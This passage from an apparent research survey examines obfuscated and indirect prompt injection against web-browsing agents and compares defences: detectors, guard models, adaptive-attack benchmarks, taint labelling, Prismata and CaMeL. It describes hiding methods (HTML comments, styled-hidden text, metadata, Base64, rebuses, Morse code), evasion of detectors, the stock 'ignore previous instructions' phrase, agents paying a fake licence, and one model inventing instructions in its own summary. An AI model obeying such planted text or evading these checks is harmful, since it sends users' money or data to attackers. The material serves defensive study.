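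The real injections included pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and warnings to AI agents to stay away. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It also found several pages with commands to delete the reader's files, but considered these commands unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts behind this increase, so it may represent few pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, where strangers can easily post text.

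Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes each of Forcepoint's ten cases, including how the instructions were hidden. Four were in HTML comments, four in text hidden by the page's styling, one in metadata, and one in plain view. One comment contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another included a long code-like string that imitated an internal control signal of Anthropic's models. Of the ten cases, this string came closest to a symbolic form, but it was a kind of forged password rather than an encoded instruction, and readable sentences accompanied it.

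Sewani writes that these attacks are active and that each one ends in a real action. His evidence is the pages themselves, and he doesn't document an agent that followed their instructions. Some of the instructions look like jokes or experiments, such as a request for a poem about corn. The four in HTML comments would reach only agents that read a page's source code.

Zscaler, another security company, went further and tested how models respond to malicious pages it had found. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, which Paganini (2026) covered on 6 July in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*. In one, a fake documentation site for programmers claimed that an error could be fixed only by buying a $3 licence. This claim appeared off-screen and again in structured metadata, which normally helps search engines understand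 a page. In the other, an imitation of a cryptocurrency site contained hidden text telling AI models to treat it as genuine.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid for the fake licence: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second campaign, two models accepted the imitation site as genuine. GPT-5.4 did so when it had other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it had only the imitation. No model accepted the imitation when its sources included the official site.

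Zscaler reports a single outcome for each model, so four out of 26 is a share of models, not a success rate over repeated attempts. The payment site displayed its payment options openly, so an agent could have concluded from the visible page alone that it needed a licence. A cryptocurrency wallet linked to the site had received money, but the amounts didn't match the price, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. Zscaler doesn't identify any agent outside its own test that paid.

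None of these reports describes an instruction in mathematical notation, emoji or pictures. The attackers hid readable sentences from human visitors with styling, comments and metadata. Khodayari and colleagues found much the same in their far larger collection. But Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari's team all searched for known phrases, so they would have missed an instruction written only in symbols or pictures. Their results show that plain hidden text is common but don't establish how rare encoded instructions are.

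Attackers might not bother with encoding yet because hidden plain text works on agents without a filter, and an attacker who targets any agent that visits the page can rely on some of them not having one. An attacker who targets one well-protected company has more reason to encode, but such an attack could involve a single page that no large search would pick up.

### The studies side by side

In the table, only the study by Rall and colleagues gave a web-reading agent both plain and encoded versions of the same instruction. The percentages can't be compared across rows because the researchers counted success differently.

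| Study | What was encoded | Agent | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Text in Base64 or unusual Unicode; the category also includes text hidden by styling | Tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents, without filters | Other strategies, with overlapping attempts | 3.4%, against 3.7% for fake messages |
| Rall and colleagues | Instructions in Base64, binary and emoji, among other versions | Agent with web access and company documents, 28 models, no filter | Same instructions in plain words | Plain text over 12%; these three encodings lower |
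| Graves | Instructions in invisible Unicode characters | Five chat models, no web page | With and without hints or a code tool | At most 1.1% with neither |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; plain words in the image, the text or both | Phone agents | Image alone, text alone, both | Highest with both |
| Cao and colleagues | Nothing; readable pop-ups, messages and emails | Computer-use and browser-use agents | Agent types and platforms | Completed: 0–51.3% for computer use, 16.7–100% for browser use |
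| Shapira and colleagues | Nothing; comments presented as help, some in images | Four web agents | Several models and nine attacker goals | 80–100% |
| Zscaler | Nothing; plain text off-screen and in metadata | Custom agent with a payment tool | 26 models | Four models paid |

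## Detecting obfuscated instructions

Detection methods differ in how much interpretation they involve. They range from comparing characters with a list to checking whether the action an agent has chosen makes sense. Methods that involve more interpretation can catch more kinds of obfuscation, but they take more computation and can flag more harmless pages by mistake.

### Fixed patterns and normalisation

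A fixed-pattern filter searches the page's extracted text for known phrases. It catches copied attacks almost instantly but misses changed spellings, and putting spaces between the letters of "lemons" may be enough to evade it. It also flags harmless text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Ant Group on detecting attacks against agents, lists risky messages beside harmless ones that resemble them. One pair contains the classic order to ignore all previous instructions and a user's request to ignore a previous question and start on a new topic. A pattern that looks for "ignore" near "previous" flags both.

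Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter searches it. The software deletes characters that take up no space, replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, and decodes standard encodings such as Base64. This can reveal text hidden by any encoding with a fixed decoding rule, provided the software applies that rule. Text encoded twice needs two passes. The filter still has to classify the result, because ordinary pages contain encodings too, and many store small images as Base64.

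Normalisation misses symbolic encoding, because no conversion table turns a printer, a waving person and a globe into "print hello world", and a formula in plain letters is already in standard form. In tests by Rall and colleagues, the encodings that normalisation does remove did worse than plain text, so normalisation mainly stops attackers from using a simple encoding to get a plain command past the pattern list.

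### Reading the screenshot

Optical character recognition extracts the words from a rendered screenshot so that a pattern list or guard model can check them. It catches words painted into a photograph, and it catches remapped fonts because it reads the displayed shapes instead of the underlying codes. It finds nothing in a row of pictures without letters, and it may miss faint or ornate lettering that the agent's model can read. SnapGuard, the detector for screenshot-based agents, therefore measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ across the image, in addition to searching the recognised words for phrases that urge an action.

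In the July slides *Operating Operator*, Kokatsu (2025) lists three safeguards in OpenAI's Operator and says there may be more. The first checks the screenshot for hostile content that may change the model's behaviour. The second uses the current page's address to check whether the site is relevant to the conversation so far. The third also uses the address, and warns if the site is sensitive.

The slides don't specify whether the screenshot check recognises text or uses a vision model, and they give no detection rate, so it is unclear whether the check could catch a rebus. The two address checks don't depend on the instruction's form. If a rebus on the soup page sent Operator to a stranger's website, the second check could flag that site without solving the rebus. The same check would miss a rebus that got Operator to add lemons to the shopping list, because the list's website is part of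 the task. Kokatsu got past the safeguards by presenting the harmful step as a small chore that the user's task seemed to require.

### Guard models that read text

A text guard model classifies a passage by its meaning, so it can catch a reworded command that no list contains. The SingGuard-NSFA guard models have between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and are trained on 185 kinds of risk. Nine of these fall under encoding and structural obfuscation, including "Mathematical Reconstruction", which expresses a request through a mathematical definition. In the risky example, f(x) is defined as a function that cracks passwords, and the model is asked to derive its implementation. The harmless example has the same wording, but the function compresses data.

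The pairs matter because a classifier learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. If every training example containing f(x) were an attack, the classifier could score well by flagging the notation, and it would then wrongly flag mathematics homework. An attack and its harmless counterpart share the same notation and sentence structure, so they differ only in the purpose of the request.

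Li and colleagues produced the pairs by giving 74 open models the definition of each risk and asking for risky examples with harmless lookalikes. Another model labelled every example, and the software discarded those whose label contradicted the intended one. After translation into 132 other languages and another round of labelling, the training set for incoming messages held 935,405 examples, about 54% of them harmless. The researchers compared several versions of the training data, but all of them included the pairs, so they argued that pairing helps without measuring its benefit.

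The table shows precision (the share of alarms that are correct), followed by recall (the share of attacks the model detects). The researchers wrote the first test set themselves and adapted the second from five public datasets.

| Guard model | Researchers' own test set | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9 billion parameters | 95.3% / 98.6% | 85.8% / 97.6% |
| AgentDoG1.5-FG | 80.0% / 90.1% | 73.7% / 99.5% |
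| Llama Guard 3 | 95.1% / 52.5% | 78.0% / 87.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 98.7% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 63.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 82.3% / 11.9% | 94.1% / 24.9% |

The comparison favours SingGuard-NSFA. Its makers defined the risks, wrote the training data and built two of the three test sets, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the results. The tests also include requests for malware, which an injection detector such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 isn't designed to flag.

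The scores are a poor guide to how well the guard would work on web pages. When the researchers adapted injections from the public datasets, they removed the surrounding text, so the guard never had to find one injected line in a long recipe. They report scores for broad groups of risks, with no separate score for mathematical notation. The guard accepts only text, so it can't process a rebus. It is also designed to detect harmful purposes, and a formula that means "add lemons" doesn't have a harmful purpose.

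The need for speed limits how thoroughly a guard can check text. SingGuard-NSFA takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per text when it only outputs scores, and 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when it first writes out its reasoning. Reasoning about one short text at each of 40 steps would add roughly two and a half to five minutes to a task.

### Guard models that read images, and checks on the action

An image guard model examines the screenshot, often together with the user's task and the page's source code. It can connect pictures with the words around them, so in principle it can solve a rebus. But to protect the agent, it has to solve every puzzle the agent can. Developers prefer small guards because the guard runs on every page, and the small models that Kasaei and colleagues tested solved few rebuses. A small guard may recognize a printer, a person and a globe but miss the instruction that a stronger agent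 reads in them.

A check on the proposed action avoids this problem. One such guard, DeAction, receives the user's task, a summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the agent's proposed action, and judges whether the action serves the task. Like any such check, it doesn't depend on the instruction's form, but it misses harmful actions that fit the task. It is also less reliable when the screenshot doesn't show what an action will do, as with a button labelled "Continue" whose destination appears only in the page's source.

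### A benchmark with attackers who adapt

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* bases its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, on buttons of this kind. Researchers at the University of Utah placed pop-ups over screenshots of ten real websites. The six pop-ups ask the visitor to pass a human-verification check, sign in, or grant a permission, and nothing in their wording reveals a harmful purpose. Clicking the button starts a file download, opens the attacker's sign-in form, or opens a page that requests access. The agent has one ordinary task on each website, such as summarising the day's news on the BBC site.

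The six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten websites combine into 180 pages for each type of agent, and each agent visited every page three times, for 540 runs per defence. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and received a screenshot of the page. The browser-use agent also received a list of the page's clickable elements. The benchmark records whether the agent reached the attacker's page, whether it did anything there, and whether it completed the attacker's goal by requesting the file, typing into the sign-in form or granting access. If the defence raised an alarm first, the run ended and the attack failed.

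In the first round, the attacker used the same pop-ups against every defence. In the second, the attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its parameters. A language model rewrote the pop-up's title, text and button label, and could change the background. It had up to ten attempts per page and received the defence's response after each. The researchers then tested the selected page in three new runs. The table shows how often the agent completed the attacker's goal.

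| Defence | Where it works | Browser use, fixed | Browser use, adapted | Computer use, fixed | Computer use, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| WARD, two sizes | Page content | 87.0–88.7% | 92.0–95.4% | 91.5–92.0% | 96.1–96.3% |
| SnapGuard | Page content | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Three simpler detectors (two for computer use) | Page content | 89.3% | 94.3–95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9–96.9% |
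| DeAction | Proposed action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Three written warnings | Agent's prompt | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
| Worked examples of caution | Agent's prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged over all defences, adapted attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on both agents. Most defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so there was little protection left to remove. The simpler detectors raised no alarm on the fixed pages, yet success against them still rose by 4 to 7 points, so a few points of the increase did not come from evasion. Presumably the rewritten pop-ups persuaded the agent more often.

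SnapGuard provided real protection at first, but partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from its measure of image complexity, and on the browser-use agent, the plain borders around the screenshots triggered them. SnapGuard had not recognised the pop-ups as attacks. An attacker who received its measurements and could change the background had an obvious way to avoid the alarm.

The same detectors did much better on pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, which spell out the attacker's task. WARD, an image guard that also reads the page's source, cut completed attacks from 35.1% to 0% on the browser-use agent and from 82.7% to 0% on the computer-use agent for pages with downloads. The two works have several authors in common, so WARD's training may have covered similar pages. Even so, the gap between 0% and 87% shows how much a detector can depend on an explicit command.

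That gap suggests that detectors would also struggle with obfuscated instructions, although the benchmark's pop-ups use ordinary words. A rebus, like a polite sign-in notice, contains no explicit command for a detector to recognise. The two may differ once they get past the detector, because a small model understands a sign-in button but may not understand a rebus.

The benchmark measures how much the defences disrupt ordinary work by counting false alarms, but it doesn't report how many tasks the agents finished. The researchers ran each defence 60 times on harmless pages, half of them with a cookie banner. No content detector raised an alarm. DeAction raised one in 43 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 with the computer-use agent. If each alarm ended the task, DeAction would stop about 72% of harmless browser-use tasks. That may overstate the disruption, because DeAction was designed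 to explain the problem so the agent could try something else. The researchers also replaced DeAction's original model with Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Hardening, delimiters, paraphrasing and guard models compared

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of guard with simpler measures that change what the agent reads. They tested agents that work through a command line, not a browser. The full benchmark placed instructions in files, settings and program output, and attacks on 19 models succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. To compare the defences, they selected 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them with five models.

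Instruction hardening put the user's task in brackets, added an instruction to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated this after every observation. Delimiters labeled each piece of outside content by type and added a reminder not to obey it. For paraphrasing, the agent's own model rewrote each text as neutral facts before the agent used it. The two guard models classified each text as malicious or benign, and the software replaced any text flagged as malicious with a placeholder.

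| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instruction hardening | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

Hardening and delimiters worked best, though neither detects hostile text. Both leave the text in place and add instructions for the model on how to treat it. Their effect on task completion under attack depended on the model. Hardening raised it by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and by 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

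Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. The paraphrasing model has to read the text first, and it may repeat the request in calmer words. If the instruction is encoded, paraphrasing could help the attacker by decoding it for the agent. The *INFUSE* comparison doesn't test this possibility. Its rewriting prompt also has the model preserve code and structured data exactly, so a formula in a code block should pass through unchanged.

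These figures are less precise than they look. Hardening, delimiters and paraphrasing were tested on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models, so the rows don't all cover the same runs. A language model scored the attacks, and in a check against human labels it missed 24 of 60 successful ones. The attackers also didn't adapt to any of the defences.

Warnings in the prompt were the best defence in *INFUSE* but did not help the browser-use agent in *AdaptiveVPI*. The two papers used different models and warnings, but differences between the attacks may also explain the result. Many of the *INFUSE* attacks ask for something clearly outside the user's task, such as opening a folder's permissions to everyone, so a warning to follow only the user's task covers them. A sign-in notice, by contrast, looks like a step the agent must complete to reach the user's goal, so the agent can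 click it while still obeying the warning.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose agents visit 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious pages and 9,999 harmless ones.

- It raises 0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms and misses 10 attacks.
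- It raises 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.
- The share of real attacks among its alarms is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%.

A person reviewing every alarm would find one attack per 112 flagged pages. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about 0.009% of harmless pages, or one in 11,110. Known injections may be even rarer than in this example, since the large search by Khodayari and colleagues confirmed at most about one per 78,000 web addresses.

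Published tests rarely measure false alarms precisely enough. The content detectors in AdaptiveVPI raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms in the example. Judging by its precision and recall, the largest SingGuard-NSFA model flagged about 4% of the harmless texts in its makers' own test set and about a third of those in the set from public sources. Both sets contain harmless texts that resemble attacks, so the rate on ordinary pages should be much lower, but the tests don't establish whether it is low enough.

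False alarms add up over a task. An agent that visits 40 harmless pages, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, has a 33% chance of at least one. If every alarm stops the agent, about a third of such tasks fail unnecessarily. If the agent asks the user each time instead, people learn to dismiss the warnings.

A second check on the flagged pages helps. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, it leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. In practice, different detectors often misclassify the same pages. Li and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the fast version screens all texts and the reasoning version explains the flagged ones to human reviewers. Both versions use the same underlying model, which makes overlapping errors more likely.

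### What detection is worth when attackers respond

The best argument for detection is that it can lower attackers' success rate even when they know how to evade it. In the invented figures for the chain from page to action, the filter caught hardly any obfuscated text, yet it cut the success rate of the attacker's best option from 15% to 4.5%, because the attacker had to switch from plain text to a form that the agent often failed to decode or obey. The benefit disappears if the attacker finds a form that passes the filter and still works well on the agent, as a polite pop-up does.

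One alarm from a detector may mean little, but many alarms from one website, or about one customer's agents, can reveal an attack campaign. An attacker who has to experiment on the live system risks raising an alarm with each failed attempt. That risk is smaller if the attacker can experiment elsewhere. The Utah team took pages that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B behind a given defence and tried them, unchanged, on two other models behind the same defence. On average, the pages worked in 84% to 95% of runs. Attackers can therefore practise on a copy of a published detector, whereas they would have to guess how a private one behaves.

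The argument against relying on detection is that the defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks designed for each of them. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the researchers got past all 12 with automated optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. A separate team had bypassed all eight injection defences it tested. These defences worked on text, and many had looked strong against fixed attacks, which mostly measure protection from people who haven't studied the defence.

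Developers have responded by training detectors on adapted attacks. WARD had already been hardened against attackers who rewrite text, but the benchmark's pop-ups still got past it. The Utah team then trained WARD's larger version on the benchmark's attack pages. Completed attacks fell to 0% on both agents, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The retrained detector was apparently flagging pop-ups in general, a shortcut that matching harmless pop-ups in the training data should discourage. The 0% was also measured on fixed pages, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the retrained detector.

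A detector with known rates of misses and false alarms is still useful for deciding when an agent should slow down, skip a passage or ask for help. It is a poor basis for letting an agent send money or delete files, since a single miss can cause irreversible harm. Those actions need limits that hold even when an attack goes undetected.

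## Treating obfuscated content as data that cannot give commands

Some hostile text will always get past detection, so developers can also limit what it can cause once the model reads it. Under the proposal for encoded instructions, an agent may decode obfuscated content and report what it says, but may not treat the decoded text as a reason to act. On the soup page, the agent could tell its user that a row of pictures seems to be an instruction to add lemons, but it could not add them for that reason. If the recipe's ingredient list includes lemons, the agent adds them because the user asked for the ingredients.

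### A test with instructions hidden in email logos

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, propose a rule of this kind and test it on an assistant that summarises an inbox. The attacker hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature, using tiny changes to the pixels or the image file's metadata. The logo looks normal to a person, and a text scanner doesn't detect the instruction. One of the assistant's tools extracts the hidden text and passes it to other agents, which treat it as an ordinary tool result.

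The defence labels the text at the moment of decoding. Software between the agents and their tools keeps a list D of decoding tools, such as character recognition and Base64 decoders, and a list C of critical tools, such as the one that sends email. When a tool t returns a result, the software assigns a label:

label = untrusted if t ∈ D or any input to t is untrusted; otherwise trusted

Anything a later tool computes from the decoded text is also labeled untrusted. The software also records which untrusted texts have entered each agent's context. It blocks a call to a tool in C if untrusted text appears in the call's arguments or in the agent's context. The context record matters because a hijacked agent could act on the hidden instruction while passing only a harmless, trusted value to the tool. Checking only the argument's label allowed such a call, but checking the context record blocked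 it.

The researchers hid 24 instructions, combining three hiding methods with eight ways of wording or disguising the text. All 24 worked on the undefended assistant. A keyword scanner and a pattern matcher each let 15 through (62.5%), even though both inspected the text after decoding. The labelling system let none through, which follows almost directly from its design, because every instruction passed through a listed decoder and targeted a listed critical tool. The test shows that the software works as specified, but not that its lists would be complete in a real product.

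The lists are a serious problem on a web page. A vision model solves a rebus internally, without calling a decoding tool, so software cannot attach the label at that point. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, where an agent paraphrases a decoded instruction outside the monitored channel. To cover a rebus, the software would have to label the whole screenshot as untrusted before the model receives it. The formula also labels a result as trusted if the tool isn't a decoder and its inputs are trusted. On its own, it would trust a plainly worded command that a page-reading tool returned, but the existing defences it extends already label such text.

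The rule also blocks legitimate work. In the test, 67% of legitimate tasks succeeded at first, and 100% succeeded once an audited procedure could approve particular decoded texts. No published test appears to have applied the rule to pictures or formulas on a live web page.

Reporting decoded text can also cause harm. Cequence, a security vendor, describes an incident on the social network X involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that can transfer cryptocurrency. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked the transfer tools, then used a reply in Morse code to tell Grok to instruct Bankrbot to send the attacker 3 billion tokens. Grok decoded the message and posted it in plain English, tagging Bankrbot, which made the transfer. On a literal reading of the rule, Grok had only decoded and reported a text. The report therefore has to keep the untrusted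 label, and posting it where another agent can read it has to count as an action.

### Exercises, icons and foreign languages

Ordinary pages contain plenty of content that an agent must decode to do what its user wants. For example, if a user asks it to solve a mathematics exercise and type the answer into a box, the agent must interpret the notation and act on the result. The rule that decoded content cannot give commands allows this only if it separates the choice of an action from the value used in it. The user chose the action of typing an answer, and the page determines only the value, say 12. If the formula works out to "click the blue link", the agent may report that but not click the link.

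A QR code is harder to handle because the address it contains determines which site the agent opens. A user who asks the agent to open a restaurant's menu from a QR code has approved opening an address without knowing what it is. The agent can decode the address, but someone still has to approve it, or software has to compare it with the restaurant's known website.

Many buttons carry only a pictogram, such as a magnifying glass for search or a bin for delete, so an agent that could never click on the basis of a decoded symbol would be unable to use many websites. These icons describe what the buttons do, and the agent clicks the magnifying glass because searching serves the user's task. An icon can misdescribe its button, such as a magnifying glass on a button that deletes a file, which misleads the agent but doesn't give it a command.

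A CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, gives a real instruction, such as to select every picture of a bicycle. It is deliberately hard for machines to read, and the task can't continue until the test is completed. Under the rule, the agent has to hand it to the user, which suits the purpose of a CAPTCHA but interrupts the task. Making an exception would be risky, since some of the fake pop-ups in the *AdaptiveVPI* benchmark imitated this kind of check.

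The PIAtlas taxonomy includes translation as a form of obfuscation. If the rule did the same, the agent would give a recipe in Portuguese less weight just because its user reads only English, even though most of the site's visitors can read it.

Whether content is obfuscated thus depends on who reads it, with what software and for what purpose. Base64 is a similar case, because websites routinely use it to store small images. Failure First, a project that tests agents on pages with injected instructions, suggests rules about which parts of a page justify decoding. It adds that these rules require reasoning about page structure, which current agent software doesn't do consistently. A rule for obfuscated content also needs a detector for obfuscation, which will miss some cases and flag some harmless content.

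The rule also targets what seems to be the weaker attack. In the direct comparison by Rall and colleagues, plain instructions worked more often than encoded ones. A polite comment saying that a page has moved is not obfuscated, so under this rule it would still influence the agent as much as ordinary text does.

### A rule based on who wrote the content

The broader rule is that nothing from an untrusted source may give commands, whatever its form. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines it through a function that assigns every input to one of two classes, command or data. The function has to meet three conditions:

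- It classifies an input by the channel it arrived through or another fixed property, never by judging the content.
- Software outside the model can check the class before anything runs, and an attacker's input can't change it.
- No input classified as data can cause an operation reserved for commands.

The first condition rules out any test for obfuscation, because such a test judges content. The test is also unnecessary under this condition, since a rebus and a plain sentence in the same forum comment get the same label. After testing Comet, Brave made a similar recommendation to always treat page content as untrusted and to check the agent's actions against the user's request.

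The obvious objection is that agents have to follow some instructions on web pages. An agent will fail to submit a form if it ignores instructions to enter the date as day, month and year, or to complete the starred fields before pressing "Next". One answer is that these instructions are only information about how to do what the user asked. But Hossen's note about a blocked export was also presented as an explanation of how to complete the user's task, and the undefended agents approved the access every time. An agent that accepts every page's description of what a task requires gives the page considerable authority.

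The source of a piece of text helps determine whether an agent should treat it as data, because form directions usually come from the site's operator and comments come from strangers. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, call a region user-generated if anyone other than the operator can change what it displays. A post's timestamp counts as user-generated, because its writer chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it does not. Applying this definition doesn't require judging what the text means, but it protects users only on sites with honest operators. Seip and colleagues have the user list trusted sites and contacts in advance.

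If the user says "follow the instructions on screen", the page defines the whole task. The system by Seip and colleagues checks requests before starting and sends this one back to the user for more detail. The user doesn't have to name every value. "Install the package that prints coloured output" is specific enough, because software can check a package name against that description.

### Training and written labels

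The easiest way to apply either rule is to train the model to follow it. In an instruction hierarchy, the operator and the user rank above third-party text, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. Seip and colleagues, who cite Wallace and colleagues (2024) for this approach, class it with other training methods as a heuristic that can lower the success rate of attacks but can't rule them out.

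Spotlighting marks untrusted text by putting delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding all of it, for instance in Base64. The prompt then tells the model that anything marked this way is data. Encoding, which attackers use to hide instructions, here shows the model which text has no authority. However, the model has to decode the page accurately to use it, so weaker models are likely to lose content and fail more tasks.

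These marks work on characters, so they can surround a formula or an emoji in extracted text. They can't surround a rebus in a screenshot unless the developer already knows which part of the image to mark. A trained hierarchy could in principle cover images if the training examples included them.

With either method, the label may be lost when the model decodes the content. Once the model works out what a rebus means, the instruction appears in its reasoning as an ordinary sentence without the label. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can affect how a model treats it more than its tag does, so the model may treat the restated instruction as its own idea.

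*The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes such a label for messages between agents. A prefix on each incoming message tells the receiving agent to treat the message as untrusted and not to follow embedded instructions. It also tells the agent to reply as it would "to a colleague's request", so the agent still has to judge which requests are acceptable. In two of the three systems that used the label, the software didn't pass on the sender's identity, and every message carried the same placeholder name. If the receiving agent summarises the message for a third agent, the summary carries no prefix unless software adds one.

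Summaries can even contain instructions that no person wrote. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, quotes an account from OpenAI of a model that summarised its own work so it could continue, and invented instructions in the summary. The model then resumed the task, and the invented instructions had no observed effect on its behaviour. OpenAI describes this as extremely rare and says it happened in a different training run from the one that produced its Astra model. Still, a system that trusts whatever the model writes about its earlier work cannot tell such instructions from the user's.

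In the *INFUSE* comparison, delimiters and stronger warnings reduced the number of tasks some models completed, and some attacks still got through.

### Removing and locking parts of the page

A second approach enforces the rule in software between the browser and the agent. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a click's effect depends on the element it targets. The software therefore has to understand the page to judge the click, but the page contains the attacker's text.

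Prismata restricts what each labelling model can read. One model receives only the user's task and selects which kinds of content the task needs: the developer's own, other users', marketplace sellers' or external content such as advertisements. Another model labels the DOM from the top down, using only each element and those that contain it. An inner element never gets more trust than the outer one. A heading such as "Reviews" can therefore determine the label for everything beneath it before the model reads any reviews.

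A third check, the action gate, looks at each button, link and form field, along with the elements that contain it, and decides whether the task requires it. The element gets the lower of the two permissions. Ordinary code then removes content that the task doesn't need and makes some of the rest read-only, so the agent can't click or type in it.

The design depends on how web pages are built. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 places with untrusted content on pages from public sites and recorded browsing tasks. In 1,086 of them (1.2%), the untrusted content enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, so an attacker's text could influence how that control was labelled. In all but 94 of these, a heading or similar cue came first and revealed the boundary. The shares are estimates because language models did most of the annotation.

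The researchers tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for evaluating agents, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. The attacks were three kinds of pop-up designed to lure the agent to a malicious site. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the malicious content. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Pop-up | Attack success, without → with Prismata | Task success, without → with Prismata |
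|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Says to ignore earlier instructions | 100.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 19.9% |
| None | not applicable | 29.9% → 26.6% |

Average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. On clean pages, the agent completed about 11% fewer tasks, and running the models cost 47% more over a set of 20 tasks. Villa and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on what appears to be the same set, and none succeeded. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate for each attack could still be as high as 14%.

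Pop-ups are fairly easy for Prismata to defend against because few tasks need advertisements, so it can often remove the whole pop-up. The main test includes no attacks inside content the user wants the agent to read, such as reviews in a shopping task. Prismata would make those reviews read-only, but the agent's model would still read them.

The label also stays on the page element, so if the agent decodes a formula in a read-only review, nothing marks the resulting instruction as untrusted. The instruction can still only lead to clicks and typing that the task allows, which would stop the agent from opening the account settings but not from choosing the wrong product. The agent might also type something private into a permitted text field, because the final check covers the target and type of action, not the text being typed.

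Prismata filters the text outline of the page but not screenshots, which Villa and colleagues leave to future work. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a defence that covers screenshots by replacing untrusted parts of the DOM with placeholders before the browser draws the page. This keeps a rebus in a masked comment out of the screenshot, even if no filter recognises it as a rebus.

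Masking depends on accurate labels. Seip and colleagues tested this system on 115 page captures that they had labelled by hand, using two language models to choose what to mask. The models left 44.1% and 36.7% of the untrusted free text visible. The original design assumes that site owners supply the labels, so these figures apply to sites whose owners don't.

### Fixing the plan before reading the page

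CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, traces this separation to a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The second model is quarantined and can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes values between its steps.

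For the soup, the program might open the page, use the quarantined model to extract the ingredients, and add each one to the shopping list. If a rebus on the page encodes an instruction to email the recipe to someone, the agent won't do so because the program has no step that sends email, even if the quarantined model solves the rebus and follows it. But a rebus can still change the values used in planned steps. If it encodes a suggestion to add lemons, the model might include lemons in its answer, and the interpreter would add them to the list.

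CaMeL therefore attaches a tag to every value that records where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs small programs, called policies, that check the tags. A policy could, for instance, block a confidential document from being sent to an address that came from a web page. This is the closest existing match to the broader rule. The tag survives decoding and summarising because everything the quarantined model produces from the page is tagged, whether the page contained a sentence, a formula or a picture.

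The content's remaining influence depends on how much the quarantined model may return. In an example from *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. A separate model with no file or network access reads each report and answers a fixed question with one of three preset words. A hostile report can change only which word the model returns, which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per call. Seip and colleagues point out that even a single bit can steer the plan into a harmful branch, if the plan contains one.

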